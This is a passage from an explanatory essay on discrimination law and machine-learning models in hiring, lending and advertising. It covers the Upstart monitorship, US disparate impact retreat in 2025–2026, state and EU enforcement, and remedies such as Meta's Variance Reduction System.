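Most of these arguments assume that the alternative is "equally accurate", and the best-documented dispute, which involves the American lending platform Upstart, is about what that means. Upstart's model uses information about borrowers' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that this could disadvantage borrowers of colour. Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

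Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for seeking alternative models. The monitor searched for alternatives by trying different combinations of the model's variables and adjusting its training settings. It found one that would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended a method for judging future alternatives instead of a particular model.

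Upstart measures accuracy with an error score, averaged over several rounds of testing on different parts of its data. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart, by using the model, had accepted that its performance might vary by that much, and that a less discriminatory model whose average error was within 10 points of the current model's should therefore count as serving the business equally well. Upstart wanted to compare the two models on the same rounds of testing and reject an alternative that was less accurate.

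Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because a round with unusually unpredictable borrowers makes both models do worse and doesn't affect the difference between them. But with enough loans, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The monitor asked the more relevant question, whether the loss would matter to the business, but the loss it would accept oddly depended on the number of rounds. With the 15 rounds that Upstart normally ran, the acceptable loss would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, although a one-point loss would have cost Upstart the same amount.

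The monitor also tested an alternative model on later loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on borrowers from the original period, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from early 2019, and better in two of five subsets. This suggests that small differences in testing may not last. However, the monitor had used data from the later period to choose which variables to remove, which gave the alternative an unfair advantage.

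A more useful standard would be the drop in model performance that a company already tolerates elsewhere. The monitor reports that some lenders keep using a model until its performance has fallen by, say, 5%, and apply the same limit to less discriminatory alternatives. Upstart replied that it was different from a bank because its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. That is a legitimate argument, but Upstart should have to show how much money would be lost. The monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed.

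Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one, and the two never agreed. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the original exactly, companies will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing". It conceded that a court might require an exact match. Upstart offered its own search method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for disparities and the first learns to reduce them. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* notes that the monitor did not validate Upstart's claims about the results.

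The monitor's experience also qualifies the claim that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists. The monitor found that less discriminatory models commonly do somewhat worse on the company's chosen measure, because the original model was designed to do as well as possible on that measure. Black and colleagues count models as equally accurate if their accuracy differs by no more than a small margin. A wider margin allows more alternatives, so a court that sets the margin largely decides whether the employer has to switch models.

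### The invented employer's alternative

The invented employer's developers run a search and find a model that also passes 750 people:

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Women passed, of 1,000 | 300 | 360 |
| Men passed, of 1,000 | 450 | 390 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Passed applicants who would succeed | 525 (70%) | 510 (68%) |

The remaining gap of three points is not statistically significant. The price is 15 fewer successful hires if the employer hires everyone who passes.

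Under the monitor's method, the standard error of the original figure is about 12.5 people. The alternative's 510 is just outside the range of 512 to 538 that the monitor would accept, though it would fall within a wider 95% range. Under Upstart's method, whether the difference of 15 successes could be chance depends on how many people the models classify differently. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the alternative replaces only 60 men with 60 women, but it could easily explain the difference if 300 people are replaced with 300 others.

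In the United States, the applicant must prove that an alternative exists and that the employer refused to adopt it, but courts disagree about how good the alternative must be. Some require an "equally effective" practice, and a model that scores 68% rather than 70% would fail that test. The standard in the federal guidelines is "substantially equally valid", which could cover a two-point difference. Black and colleagues argue that the 1991 Act rejected the strict standard of *Wards Cove*, so an alternative may perform slightly worse or cost somewhat more. The applicant has a plausible case, but she would probably lose before a judge who required equal performance. She can prove refusal more easily if the developers showed managers the alternative and the managers rejected it. If she first presents it in court, the employer can adopt it and say that it never refused.

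In Britain, the employer has to prove that its model is proportionate, but not that every alternative was impossible. In *Hardys & Hansons v Lax* (2005), about an employee who wanted to share her job after maternity leave, the Court of Appeal held that a practice need only be reasonably necessary. But as in *Homer*, the tribunal has to strike the balance itself. In *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice* (2013), about part-time judges' pensions, the Supreme Court observed that it is difficult to justify a measure without having examined the alternatives at the time. British law therefore already gives employers a strong reason to look for less discriminatory models, even without a formal duty to do so.

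European Union law also puts the burden on the employer. The employer could argue that the alternative achieves its aim less well, so the original remains necessary. If the court agreed, it would still have to decide, as in *CHEZ*, whether the harm was out of proportion to the benefit. In both Britain and the EU, the case will probably depend on how much the 15 hires are worth.

If the employer trains air traffic controllers, 15 more failures among 750 recruits could be expensive, and a mistake that training did not catch could be dangerous. For an ordinary office job, the employer might only have to provide some extra supervision and refill a few more vacancies. In return, 60 more women would pass the screening, an increase of a fifth. The employer would lose less if passing led only to an interview. With 200 jobs to fill, it would have far more capable candidates than it needed under either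 model, and it would reject some of the less capable ones after interviewing them.

Bias in managers' ratings may also account for part of the measured loss. If managers wrongly rate 20 in every 100 women as failures, the employer undercounts the original model's successful hires by 60 and the alternative's by 72. The real difference would then be 3 successful hires instead of 15. The employer should not be able to rely on a small loss in accuracy if the bias in its measure of success is larger than that loss.

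For most jobs, a British tribunal or an EU court would therefore have good grounds to find the original model unjustified. But the applicant could not necessarily insist on an impact ratio of 1, because each further improvement might mean losing more successful hires. At some point on the frontier, the employer's loss would outweigh the gain for women.

### Is choosing the fairer model itself discrimination?

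The employer would be choosing the alternative because it passes more women, and at least 60 men who passed under the original model would now fail. One of them might claim intentional discrimination. In the United States, he would rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had held exams to fill senior posts in its fire department, and the results left it unable to immediately promote any Black candidate. The city feared a disparate impact claim and discarded the results. A group of firefighters, all but one of them white, sued.

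The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that the city had made a decision based on race, which Title VII allowed only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides a large racial gap, the city needed strong evidence that the examinations were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. One suggested alternative was to give more weight to the oral examination, but the Court saw no evidence that this would have been an equally valid way to choose officers.

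The main reply is that New Haven threw out the results after candidates had studied for and taken the examinations. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it fairly for people of every race. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical employer can compare models before it uses one, or choose a new one for the next hiring round. It would face much greater legal risk if it had already told 450 men that they had passed and then reran the screening to replace some of them.

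Another reply is that the new model makes no decision about any individual because of sex. It gives a CV the same score whether it comes from a man or a woman. Black and colleagues make this point about *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down universities' use of race in admissions. They argue that the case concerned preferences for individual applicants, whereas a developer who compares the racial effects of several models is pursuing equality by neutral means. They add that the Court decided the case under the Constitution's equal protection clause, which does not apply directly to private employers.

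Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be strange if adopting one were automatically unlawful. A critic could still cite *Feeney*, since an employer that picks a model for its effect on women seems to be acting "because of" that effect. The wider question of whether Title VII can constitutionally make employers liable for refusing such alternatives remains open.

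These replies do not cover every method. Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the employer could not lower the pass mark for women. Black and colleagues accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns, and setting λ above zero would count as such training. Choosing between models trained in the ordinary way is legally safer.

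In Britain, if a man lost his place under the alternative model, the test in *James* would be whether he would have passed but for being a man. He would not have passed if the model would have rejected the same CV from a woman. But a search for alternatives can produce a model that raises women's pass rate by rewarding something found almost only on women's CVs, such as maternity leave. That model would have learned a proxy that favours women, which might give the man a claim of direct discrimination. The employer should therefore test the alternative for proxies as thoroughly as the original.

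## Who can enforce the law

Even if an applicant has a strong case against the hypothetical employer's model, someone has to bring it. In the United States, almost all the federal agencies that used to pursue disparate impact claims have stopped, leaving private claimants and the states to bring them. European equality bodies are gaining powers, but many cannot issue binding decisions.

### The federal retreat

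President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, and the Attorney General to identify state laws that impose it. The order could not change Title VII, because only Congress can amend a statute.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) closed its pending disparate impact charges at the end of September 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*. A rejected applicant can still sue, but she must first file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days, or 300 if her state has its own agency. If the EEOC closes the charge, it sends her a notice that gives her 90 days to sue. But she loses a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records before anyone sues,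 and the chance that the agency will take the case itself.

The EEOC is also giving up data and guidance that private claimants use. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the sex and race of their staff in ten broad job categories. In July 2026, the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Such reports were among the few useful documents the plaintiffs obtained in *Mobley*.

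In October 2026 the EEOC sent its proposed repeal of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review. The repeal was not yet final when Law360 reported this in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 29 October the EEOC revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. Employers who screen applicants are still subject to Title VII, but they have less official advice on how to comply with it.

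### The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked it whether the agency's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. On 9 June 2026, the office answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the approach was unconstitutional.

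The Office argued that because government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure private employers to do so either. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that could be liable for the effect alone has a reason to adjust its decisions until the racial balance looks safe. The Office's main example was *Ricci*, where New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam results for fear of a disparate impact claim.

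The opinion relied on two recent Supreme Court decisions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act that prohibits discriminatory results applies only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. In *Allen v. Milligan*, decided a week before the opinion, the Court referred to "our color-blind Constitution". According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the Court had never before declared the Constitution color-blind.

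The Office did not conclude that the disparate impact provisions of Title VII were void. It read them as a way of detecting hidden intentional discrimination, and set three conditions for liability. It considered all three essential:

| The Office's condition | The usual reading of Title VII | Effect on the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that common selection methods are job related | The employer must prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The employer would probably win by showing that most of the people the model passes succeed |
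| The claimant must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors | The claimant must show that the practice causes a disparate impact | The employer could blame the certificate that fewer of the women hold |
| The claimant must always prove that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity | The claimant needs an alternative only if the employer has proved business necessity | An alternative with a 68% success rate instead of 70% would fail |

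*The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the employment law firm Epstein Becker Green, argues that the DOJ opinion binds only the EEOC. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Judges may still find its reasoning persuasive, and employers will cite it in court.

The opinion also leaves aside age discrimination, because the Constitution gives governments much more freedom to distinguish by age than by race. It therefore doesn't apply to the age claims in *Mobley*. The opinion covers the invented applicant's claim about sex, but its argument is weaker there because the Office relied mostly on cases about race, and courts review official distinctions by sex less strictly than distinctions by race.

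### The case against the opinion

JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* quotes several former Justice Department lawyers who oppose the opinion. One of them, Regan Rush, objected that it "treats discrimination as if it only exists when someone openly admits to it". This is overstated, because the Office would let courts infer intent from statistics and other circumstances. The text of the statute supports a stronger objection to the opinion.

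Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job related and necessary, which it defined as both producing the evidence and persuading the court. A presumption that tests are job related reverses that burden. Congress also made an employer's refusal of an alternative a second ground for liability, whereas the Office would make the claimant prove an alternative in every case. The Office cited *Wards Cove* for the requirement that the alternative be equally effective, including in cost, although Congress had told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood before that decision.

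The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office listed aptitude tests and high school graduation among the requirements that courts should presume to be job related, and Duke Power required both. The Office answered that the company's history pointed to a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is fair, but the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without relying on any intent to discriminate.

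On the constitutional question, the Office cited the Supreme Court's warning in *Inclusive Communities* about liability "based solely on a showing of a statistical disparity". Title VII does not impose liability on that basis, because an employer always has the chance to justify the practice. The Court also accepted in that judgment that authorities may pursue racial equality by race-neutral means. The Office took the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

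This creates a problem for anyone comparing models. Suppose an employer has two equally accurate models, one of which passes more Black applicants. In the Office's view, choosing that model for that reason discriminates against white applicants, but the Office would also treat refusing it as a sign of discrimination against Black applicants.

The opinion is therefore a weak reading of the present statute, but it may be a better guide to what the Supreme Court will do. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that lawyers and scholars see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not end disparate impact liability, because Congress has since written it into Title VII. The Court would also have to strike down that provision or reinterpret it, as it did with the Voting Rights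 Act in *Callais*.

Some employers are testing less. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, warned that courts were unlikely to hear cases about current practices before President Trump's term ends. An employer that stops testing now may therefore have to defend its model under a later administration that enforces the law again, without records showing that it tested the model.

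### Lending, housing and federal funding

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. For decades its main regulation, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact through an "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that has been in force since 21 July 2026. It argues that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May, together with the community investment group Rise Economy and two firms that test lenders' models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027.

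The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to the National Consumer Law Center's press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The plaintiffs also object to the CFPB's new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The outcome is uncertain. State attorneys general told the CFPB that the Act, properly read, authorises disparate impact claims, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). But Congress never added a provision like Title VII's to this Act, and, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people whom lenders refuse in the meantime, because the Act protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later finds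 the regulation invalid.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and part of the credit statute, followed on 7 August 2026. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* announced that the agency would no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context and had never had the authority to do so. The FTC will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination. The commissioners also criticized the evidence used in disparate impact cases, calling the estimation of race from surnames and addresses "dodgy" and the four-fifths rule suspect. The statement does not override state law.

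Private claimants are in a stronger position in housing, because under *Inclusive Communities* the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact. Claimants such as the homeowners suing State Farm therefore do not depend on the discriminatory effects rule of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which HUD has proposed to repeal. State attorneys general objected that the repeal would confuse housing providers and shift work to state agencies, according to Orrick (2026).

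HUD has also tried to change who else can enforce the Act. American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance* reports that a group of states sued over guidance that they say threatens the referral of complaints to states with broader laws than the federal one. NFHA's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge blocked a HUD plan to end funding for more than 100 local non-profit groups that investigate discrimination. These groups often find and support the people who sue.

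The change to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act may have the greatest effect. Title VI prohibits race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most universities and hospitals. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI. Only the agency that made the rules can enforce them, so nobody can once it repeals them. The Justice Department repealed its rules in December 2025. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that the Education Department's rules were still in place but that the department planned to rescind them. Without those rules, a rejected student could not use Title VI to challenge a university's admissions model for its racial effects alone.

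### What the states can do

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (NFHA, 2026). Some states have also strengthened their laws. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* describes a New York amendment, in force since 19 December 2025, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect even if no one intended to discriminate. New Jersey added disparate impact to the rules under its anti-discrimination law at about the same time.

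Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems and defined a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, which gives an applicant a much better chance of finding the records she needs. She can sue under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act regardless of any changes to Title VII, and the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results.

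Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The zip code rule is easy to apply but would not cover a model that infers the same information from schools and previous employers.

Texas took the opposite approach. Its AI law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under a provision quoted in the National Law Review, disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. A Texas employer could still be liable under Title VII, but the applicant would have to bring that case herself.

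In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature then postponed it to June 2026, under pressure from businesses that wanted it narrowed or replaced. The law may have changed since, so an applicant would need to check the current version before relying on it. The 2024 version left enforcement to the attorney general and gave individuals no right to sue.

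In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

The best example of state enforcement against a lending model is from Massachusetts. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans.

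Earnest's underwriting model used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans, as one input. Applicants from colleges with high rates got worse scores, even if they had reliably repaid other debts. Campbell alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. Until 2023, Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the permit for permanent residents.

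Campbell also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on its staff's discretionary decisions and had failed to test the models for disparate impact. The company agreed to set up written policies, testing and oversight for its models and to report to her office. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the default rate was a justified measure of risk.

The default rate was easier to challenge than most learned proxies because someone at Earnest had chosen to include it, it had a name, and an official could look up which colleges had high rates. The allegation that Earnest failed to test its model would work equally well against a model with no such obvious feature because, as in the *Bridges* case in Britain, the official would not have to find the proxy first.

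Campbell also had an advantage over a private claimant, because Massachusetts law lets the attorney general demand documents during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit. She relied on the state's consumer protection law as well as the federal credit statute. The CFPB's new rule weakens the federal claim in such a case, but a state can still sue under its own consumer protection law. Borrowers cannot expect the same help in a state whose attorney general has no interest in disparate impact.

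### Equality bodies in the European Union

Every EU country has at least one equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination. These bodies' powers have differed so much that the EU adopted two directives in 2024 to set minimum standards. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex equality in employment, and Directive 2024/1499 covers most of the other EU equality rules, including those on race. Governments had until 19 June 2026 to put both directives into national law.

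Equality bodies must now be independent and have enough staff, technical resources and money. The preamble to the directives mentions the resources to assess whether automated systems comply with equality law. The bodies must be able to investigate suspected discrimination and to submit observations to a court. Each country must also let them do at least one of three things: sue on a victim's behalf, join a case in support of a victim, or sue in their own name in the public interest.

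An equality body's most useful power against a learned proxy would be to sue in its own name. A job applicant may never find out that a model marked her down, but an equality body could bring a case based on a test, like the one Global Witness ran on Meta's adverts, without waiting for a victim to come forward. The directives do not require governments to grant this power.

The directives also let each country choose whether its equality body issues binding decisions or only opinions. The Dutch and French decisions against Meta were not binding, so Meta could dispute the French one without appealing. Bulgaria's equality commission, by contrast, can issue decisions that bind companies. The *CHEZ* case reached the Court of Justice because the electricity company challenged the commission's decision on the high meters in court.

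In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited a credit company's scoring practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company had used a statistical model to score a man on his age, sex, native language and place of residence, and refused him credit for an online purchase without assessing his own income or payment history. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. But the company had written the protected characteristics into its formula, so the tribunal did not have to look for proxies.

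Germany has one of the weaker systems. Its General Equal Treatment Act gives most claimants only two months to make a claim and does not let associations sue in their own name. In a 2023 legal opinion for the country's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh recommended bringing algorithmic decisions expressly within the Act and giving the agency and claimants rights to information about them. Critics object that the government's reform of the Act ignores algorithms. The Act's general ban on indirect discrimination already covers models that use learned proxies, but the omission leaves German applicants with the difficulty that defeated Galina Meister, who could not obtain the evidence she needed.

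### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act will add a second group of enforcers, the market surveillance authorities that supervise AI systems on sale or in use. Most of what they could enforce against a hiring or lending model does not apply yet:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
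| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

From December 2027, providers of hiring software will have to examine their training data for possible biases and document how the system works. Anyone will be able to complain to an authority that a provider has not done so. The authority could then act against the provider without proof that any particular applicant suffered discrimination. But complying with these duties will not be a defence to a discrimination claim, and a claimant will have to prove more than a breach of them.

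The Act generally does not cover high-risk systems that were already on the market before the duties apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption may matter less for models than for machinery, because vendors often retrain models. Early disputes are likely over whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

### Britain's regulator

The Equality and Human Rights Commission has wider powers than many equality bodies in the EU. The Equality Act 2006 allows it to investigate organisations it suspects of discrimination and to make them produce documents. If it finds a breach, it can serve a notice requiring the organisation to draw up a plan to stop. It can also enforce the public sector equality duty, which South Wales Police broke in *Bridges*. It can seek an injunction, pay for a claimant's case or intervene in a case brought by someone else,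 but it cannot fine anyone or award compensation.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission has used its power to fund cases to challenge the use of AI. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app after repeated checks in which software compared his selfies with his profile photograph. The Commission and a drivers' union helped to fund his claim. Uber settled in 2024 and Manjang received compensation, but there was no ruling that later claimants could cite. The Commission can support only a small number of cases, so most British applicants have to bring their own claims in an employment tribunal.

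### Groups that no enforcer can protect

Even a well-funded regulator can act only within the grounds and sectors that the law covers. The EU directives leave large gaps outside employment:

| Characteristic | Employment | Goods and services, including credit and housing | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sex | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
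| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU directives would not help a borrower if a lender's model learned a proxy for disability, although a job applicant could challenge the same proxy in a hiring model. In 2008, the European Commission proposed a directive to close this gap, but it needs the agreement of every member state, which it has never had. Many countries go further in their own laws. For example, Britain's Equality Act covers disability in lending, and French law protects people from discrimination based on where they live or on their economic vulnerability.

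Poverty is not a protected ground under the directives or Title VII, so a model that marks down applicants from poor districts is open to challenge only if the people it harms are also disproportionately from a protected group. The Court of Justice has refused to add grounds to the list. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder said that his employer had dismissed him for being obese. The court held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination for obesity, though obesity may sometimes amount to a disability.

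Models can also create groups that no legislator has considered. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter gives dog owners and sad teenagers as examples of groups that algorithms may treat worse. Some groups, such as people who scroll through a web page at a certain speed, may not have a name. Wachter argues that the law should protect these groups because people cannot realistically discover or change the trait that counts against them, much as they cannot change their ethnic origin.

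Deciding which of these groups deserve protection is difficult. Every model sorts people, and an employer must be able to prefer people with some traits over others. Discrimination law has mostly protected groups with a history of exclusion, and dog owners have no such history. Requiring a good reason for every distinction would be fairer to individuals, but it would turn equality law into a general review of the quality of decisions.

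If the invented employer's model had rejected applicants because of their CVs' file format, and women and men used each format equally often, a rejected applicant would have no discrimination claim in any of the three legal systems. In Europe, she could ask for an explanation under data protection law. If many employers bought the same model, it might reject her at all of them for the same irrelevant reason, as may have happened to some pymetrics applicants.

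## What a court or regulator can order

If the rejected applicant wins, a court can make the employer pay her and may be able to make it change or abandon the model. Payment alone leaves the learned proxy in place. An order to change the model may also leave the proxy in place if the order targets only one feature and the model can learn the same thing from others.

### Compensation

If an American claimant proves only disparate impact under Title VII, a judge can order the employer to hire her and pay her lost wages, unless it would have rejected her anyway. She cannot get punitive damages or damages for distress, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination. British tribunals can also compensate for injury to feelings. For claims brought from April 2025, the guideline range for less serious cases was £1,200 to £12,100. If the indirect discrimination was unintentional, as it will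 be for most employers using a learned proxy, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards money.

The Racial Equality Directive requires sanctions to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but leaves the amounts to each country. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a sex discrimination case, the Court of Justice allowed Germany to cap awards at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway. It did not allow a cap on the combined total for several applicants, which matters when one model rejects hundreds of people.

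Models make it unusually easy to identify who lost out. When the auditor in the invented example neutralised the pattern of career gaps and part-time work, 60 more women passed, and the auditor could name them. But these women had lost only a place in the next round, so a court would have to estimate each one's chance of getting the job.

### Orders that change the model

A ban on using the model ends its use of the proxy at once, but women may do no better if the employer goes back to the recruiters whose callbacks trained it. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and the models built from them. Deletion stops a company from reviving the old model, but a new one trained on similar decisions would probably learn similar proxies.

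An order to remove a feature can fail, even though it sounds more precise, because a retrained model can use other features as substitutes. In the hypothetical example, a model retrained without employment dates could reproduce the full 15-point gap.

Facebook had the same problem with housing adverts. Its Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. After a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook replaced the tool for housing adverts with a version that did not use sex, age or postcode. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside audit that still found demographic bias in the new version. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie's argument that withholding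 race from sentencing algorithms would not prevent racial disparities and could widen them.

A court could order the employer to retrain its model. If the developers train the new model to predict the same callbacks, a proxy will be as useful for that prediction as it was before. A better target, such as scores on blind-marked work samples, would remove much of that usefulness. The order should also require a fresh test of selection rates, since nobody can predict which features the new model will use.

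Lowering the cut-off usually raises the impact ratio but leaves the ranking unchanged. People with career gaps still rank below equally capable people without them, so if recruiters read down the list, the proxy affects who gets an interview instead of who passes the screening.

Monitoring does not change the model, but it can detect a gap whichever features cause it. Publishing selection rates also leaves the proxy in place, though it gives future applicants figures they usually struggle to get. In *Feryn*, the Court of Justice suggested that a national court could publicise a finding of discrimination at the employer's expense, or issue an injunction.

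Since 2015, British employment tribunals have been able to recommend only steps that reduce the harm to the claimant, so they cannot tell an employer to fix its model for later applicants. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would have to seek an injunction to require that fix.

### United States v. Meta

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the algorithms that choose who sees housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The two sides settled the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a civil penalty of $115,054, gave up its replacement for Lookalike Audiences in housing adverts and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. If the two sides had failed to agree on targets for the system, the settlement would have lapsed and, according to the department's announcement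 at the time, the case would have gone to court.

The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people to whom Meta shows the housing advert. For each advert, Meta calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of advert's displays|

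where people count for more in the eligible audience if they see more adverts. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 60% of the displays, the variance is 10%. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses.

Imana and colleagues explain how the system narrows the gap. Adverts compete in an auction for each user's attention, and the highest total value wins:

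total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. A learned proxy would most likely enter through this prediction. The system adjusts the bid and leaves the prediction unchanged. If Meta rates one user half as likely to click as another, doubling the bid for the first user offsets the difference.

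A second model decides whether to raise or lower the bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the advert's latest variance, but not the user's sex or race. This can work only if the summary contains information related to sex and race, so Meta is in effect using one learned proxy to offset another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the result is the same as if Meta had used sex and race directly.

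The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court. They rose in three steps during 2023. Each target is the share of housing adverts that must stay within a given variance. The last column shows what the reviewer reported in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). These are the figures for adverts with more than 1,000 displays:

| Variance | Target by end of 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
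|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all adverts with at least 300 displays. The margin was smaller in late 2023, when Guidehouse found that 58.8% of these adverts were within 5% for estimated race, against a target of 56.8%.

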